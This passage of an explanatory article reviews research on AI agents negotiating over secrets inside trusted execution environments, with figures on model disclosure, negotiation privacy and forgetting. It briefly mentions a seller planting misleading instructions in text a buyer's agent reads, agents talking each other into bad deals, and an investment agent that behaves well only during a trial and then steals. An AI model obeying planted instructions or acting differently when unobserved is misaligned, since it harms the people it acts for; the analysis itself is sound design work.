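5. If both accept, the system releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller together. Otherwise it deletes everything.

The model assumes that the seller gets what she could have earned alone, and that the agents split the additional gain from a deal equally. Her share of the value is then (1 + α)/2.

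Suppose Alice's battery is worth $10 million with Bob's investment and $4 million without it, so α is 0.4. The deal creates a gain of $6 million, which they split equally. Bob pays Alice $7 million, which leaves each of them $3 million better off than without the deal.

Alice would not do better by holding back part of the design. If she could split it and showed only half, Bob would pay $3.5 million for that half. She could earn another $2 million from the other half on her own, for a total of $5.5 million.

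A seller can also use cryptography to prove facts about a secret without revealing it. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer has to know which facts to ask about. A buyer who wants a forklift might accept proof that an invention can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, then find out after paying that he has bought an elephant. An agent that sees the whole invention would notice the problem. Proving a fact can also give away valuable information. During the Second World War, confirmation that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programs even without any details.

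### If the hardware or the agents fail

The result depends on a TEE that nobody can break into. To reduce this risk, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several TEEs from different providers, so that any k of them would have to collude to recover it. If p is the chance of getting caught and C is the penalty for each provider, collusion doesn't pay as long as

(1 − p) · ω/k ≤ p · C

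In one example, three of five providers would have to collude, with a 4.4% chance of getting caught, and each would lose $7.5 billion in future business if caught. The scheme could then protect secrets worth up to about $1 billion. If an invention is worth more than the scheme can protect, the seller reveals only the part that is safe. With a limit of $5 million, Alice would show half her design and end up with $5.5 million, which is still better than $4 million.

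Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc. The 4.4% figure is based on the assumption that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to detect. If each provider's risk of detection were independent of the others', the limit would fall to about $340 million. The thief in the calculation is also a provider with billions to lose, whereas the memory attacks of 2025 and 2026 required only cheap equipment and physical access, which a technician might have. Splitting the secret also helps only if no single machine ever reassembles it. Bob's agent has to read the whole design, so it would have to run either under MPC, which is extremely slow, or inside a single TEE that an attacker could target.

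The model also allows for mistakes by letting Bob's agent offer too much or too little by a random amount. Alice's agent rejects any offer below her share, and Bob's spending limit caps the overpayments. If Alice's share were 60%, Bob would still profit on average with errors of up to 60% of the value of the best possible invention, or up to 40% without a spending limit. At her 70% share, the same calculation gives 36% and 30%.

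Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the arrangement tolerates very unreliable agents. But even tiny errors prevent half of all deals in their model, because half of the offers fall slightly short and Alice's agent rejects them. A sensible agent would be more flexible, since any price above $4 million leaves Alice better off.

A more serious omission is that the analysis treats errors as random, when either side could cause them deliberately. Alice writes the text that Bob's agent reads, so she can plant misleading claims or instructions in it, like the business in the regulator's audit. Bob's agent might talk Alice's agent into selling for a dollar. Both parties should therefore have ordinary code enforce their price limits. A minimum of $4 million guarantees that Alice does no worse than she would alone. Bob's limit protects him less, because his agent could still pay the full amount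 for a worthless design.

### A market where buyers can look first

In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) had already tested agents that inspect information and forget what they don't buy. They built a simulated market that sold passages from 725 research papers. A buyer's agent received a question and a budget, and sellers' agents offered it relevant passages at fixed prices. The buyer's agent read the best offers in full and chose which to buy, and the software erased the rest from the agent's memory. The agent then wrote an answer using only the passages it had bought.

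In one experiment, Rahaman and colleagues offered agents a passage known to answer the question and two others. Some agents could read the passages before buying, while others saw only the titles of the papers and sections. Agents that read the passages bought only the right one more often, by 18 percentage points for Llama 2, 17 for GPT-4 and 5 for GPT-3.5. Inspection also led to better answers for the same amount of money. Without inspection, spending more than $50 of the simulated currency improved the answers little.

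The agents' choices depended on the order of the offers, and GPT-3.5 sometimes bought two rewordings of the same passage. It stopped doing this when the prompt told it to simulate a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. These models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

It did not test whether the forgetting was secure. The software deleted rejected passages by design, and nobody tried to leak one. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) raises the further problem that an agent can read a passage in full and still misjudge it for lack of related information. A convincing study is worth much less if another paper has refuted it. The proposed remedy is a recursive form of inspection.

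### Telling ten models that they are in a TEE

In the NDAI model, the seller's agent reveals everything if the TEE is secure and nothing otherwise. A language model can't observe whether the TEE it is running in is secure, because the computation is the same either way, so it can rely only on the text in its context. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tests how that text affects what a model discloses.

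Bottazzi and Park had ten models each play the seller's agent for ten inventions. Each model received a summary of the NDAI theory and a message in which the buyer's agent asked for full technical details. The prompt then described one of four situations. In the first, the model was told that there was no TEE and that messages might leak. In the other three, it was told that it was in a TEE. In two of those three, the model also had to call a tool that checked the attestation. The check passed in one and failed in the other. Bottazzi and Park ran each combination of model, invention and situation five times, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing about the invention) to 1 (revealed everything).

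| Model | No TEE | TEE, no check | TEE, check passed | TEE, check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
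| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

A failed check made every model disclose less, while a passed check made seven models disclose more and three disclose less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can reliably detect signs of danger but can't reliably verify safety.

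Both halves of that conclusion need qualification. The first prompt also signaled danger by warning that messages might leak, yet the models still disclosed 30% on average, and GPT-4o disclosed 63%. GPT-5.2 disclosed 44% even after a failed check. The average effect of a passed check is small mostly because of two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without them, the average rises from 0.39 to 0.54. At least half of those two models' replies after a passed check scored exactly zero, so those replies may have only reported the result of the check.

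The scores also reflect bargaining style, since a model might believe that the TEE is secure and still hold back details until it sees an offer. The researchers did not use a real TEE, which would have hidden the replies they needed to score. But the models' reluctance seems to matter in practice. In an earlier test with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park expected confidential NDAI-style negotiations to produce more alliances, but the models sent fewer messages and formed fewer, weaker alliances.

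An intermediary can avoid the problem because the model doesn't need to assess the environment it runs in. Alice can check the attestation herself before sending the design, and ordinary code can then pass the whole file to Bob's agent. In a TCME, a single model reads both parties' inputs, so there is no seller's agent to withhold information.

### What a sequence of offers reveals

Bargaining can reveal a secret that neither side states. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives an example in which Alice's agent negotiates the price of health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, so its increases shrink from $250 to $100. If they keep shrinking at the same rate, the offers will level off at about $3,017, so the insurer can guess the budget fairly accurately. Encrypting the budget doesn't help, because the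 insurer has to see the offers.

Rani studied agents that follow a fixed formula. With a first offer of F, a budget of B and T rounds, the offer in round t is

F + (B − F) · (t/T)^a

where a controls how quickly the agent concedes. Anyone who knows the formula and its settings can work out B from F and one later offer, and the offer in the last round is B itself.

Rani's defense adds random noise to each offer. The noise is large in the early rounds and shrinks toward the end, so it doesn't disrupt an agreement that is close. If the noise pushes an offer above the budget, the software lowers the offer to the budget.

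To test this, Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000, and trained three kinds of classifier to estimate the budget from the offers. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 5% of the range, or about $300. The classifiers were right 82% to 83% of the time without noise and 33% to 40% of the time with it. Always guessing the middle of the range would be right about 10% of the time. Noise also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 97.0% to 90.4% and made negotiations take about 43% longer.

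All 3,000 negotiations came from Rani's own formula, which makes the budget unusually easy to recover, so the 83% is not an estimate of how much real agents leak, and the defense may work differently for them. The classifiers had also trained only on offers without noise. Rani tested one attack that adapted to the noise, but it was right only 34% of the time, less often than the best classifier that had not adapted, so a stronger attack would probably do better.

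The noise also makes the deal slightly worse for Alice, the buyer. The final price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the budget, so with a $3,000 budget she would pay about $54 more. But Rani measures success by this percentage and counts the increase as an improvement.

Rani proves that the method satisfies differential privacy, but the proof assumes that the software caps offers at a public figure above the budget. In the experiments, the software capped them at the budget itself, so an insurer who saw the same highest offer twice could guess that it was the budget. The guarantee is weak even if the assumption holds. By the formula in the proof, the last round alone has an ε of 20, so an offer can be up to 485 million times as likely under one budget as under another. Rani acknowledges that the total ε may be large and relies on the experiments as evidence of protection.

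Language models seem to be worse than trained classifiers at exploiting such clues. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models negotiate prices with a simulated opponent whose price limit, urgency and bargaining stance were hidden. The models' estimates of these did not improve over ten rounds. All 13 got worse deals when the opponent's messages contained useful clues about its stance, apparently because friendly messages led them to concede too much. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), models described the other side's preferences accurately when given information about them, but didn't reliably get better deals. This should reassure Alice only slightly, because an insurer with records of thousands of past negotiations can train a classifier.

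### What forgetting can and can't hide

If both agents bargain inside a TEE, Bob's agent sees the individual offers and can use them to push for a better price, but Bob never sees them. The system then erases the offers, so he can't use them in the next deal.

Forgetting can even benefit the side that forgets. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) give the example of a shop that sells to the same customer on two days. He values the product equally on both days, and the shop knows only that this value is between $0 and $10. If the shop remembers him, its best strategy is to charge $3 on the first day, then $6 on the second if he bought and $3 again if he didn't. A customer who values the product at $5 anticipates this and waits, and the shop earns $4.50 on average. If the shop forgets him overnight, it charges $5 on both days, so no customer has a reason to wait, and it earns $5.00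 on average.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes a similar effect on trust. Alice wants an AI agent to invest her money, but only after a free trial. If the agent can tell when the trial is over, its best strategy is to behave well during the trial and then steal the money, so Alice never hires it. An agent that can't tell risks being caught stealing during the trial, so it behaves well throughout, and both sides gain.

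In the shop example, the customer has to be able to check that the shop forgets. A shop that only promised to forget could earn more by secretly keeping a record and offering a lower price to anyone who hadn't bought the day before. Customers who suspected this would have a reason to wait again. Schlegel and Sun therefore suggest using TEEs to make such promises credible.

Erasure can't hide the outcome, however. Suppose Bob didn't know how much Alice could have earned without him. After the battery deal, he has a design worth $10 million and knows he paid $7 million. If the agents split the gain equally, the price is halfway between Alice's alternative and the full value, so her alternative must have been $4 million. He could use that figure when they negotiate over her next invention.

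If Bob's agent offers up to its limit and still fails to buy, Bob also learns that Alice wanted more. He could raise the limit a little each time and find her minimum, just as Alice found his fortune through repeated comparisons.

The parties can restrict the outcome as they would any other answer. If they allow only four prices, $2.5 million, $5 million, $7.5 million and $10 million, there are five possible outcomes, including no deal, so one run can reveal at most 2.3 bits about Alice's alternative. The software would round the $7 million price to $7.5 million, and both sides would still gain. Bob could conclude only that Alice's alternative was worth between $2.5 million and $7.5 million. But some deals with a small gain would fail because none of the four prices would suit both sides.
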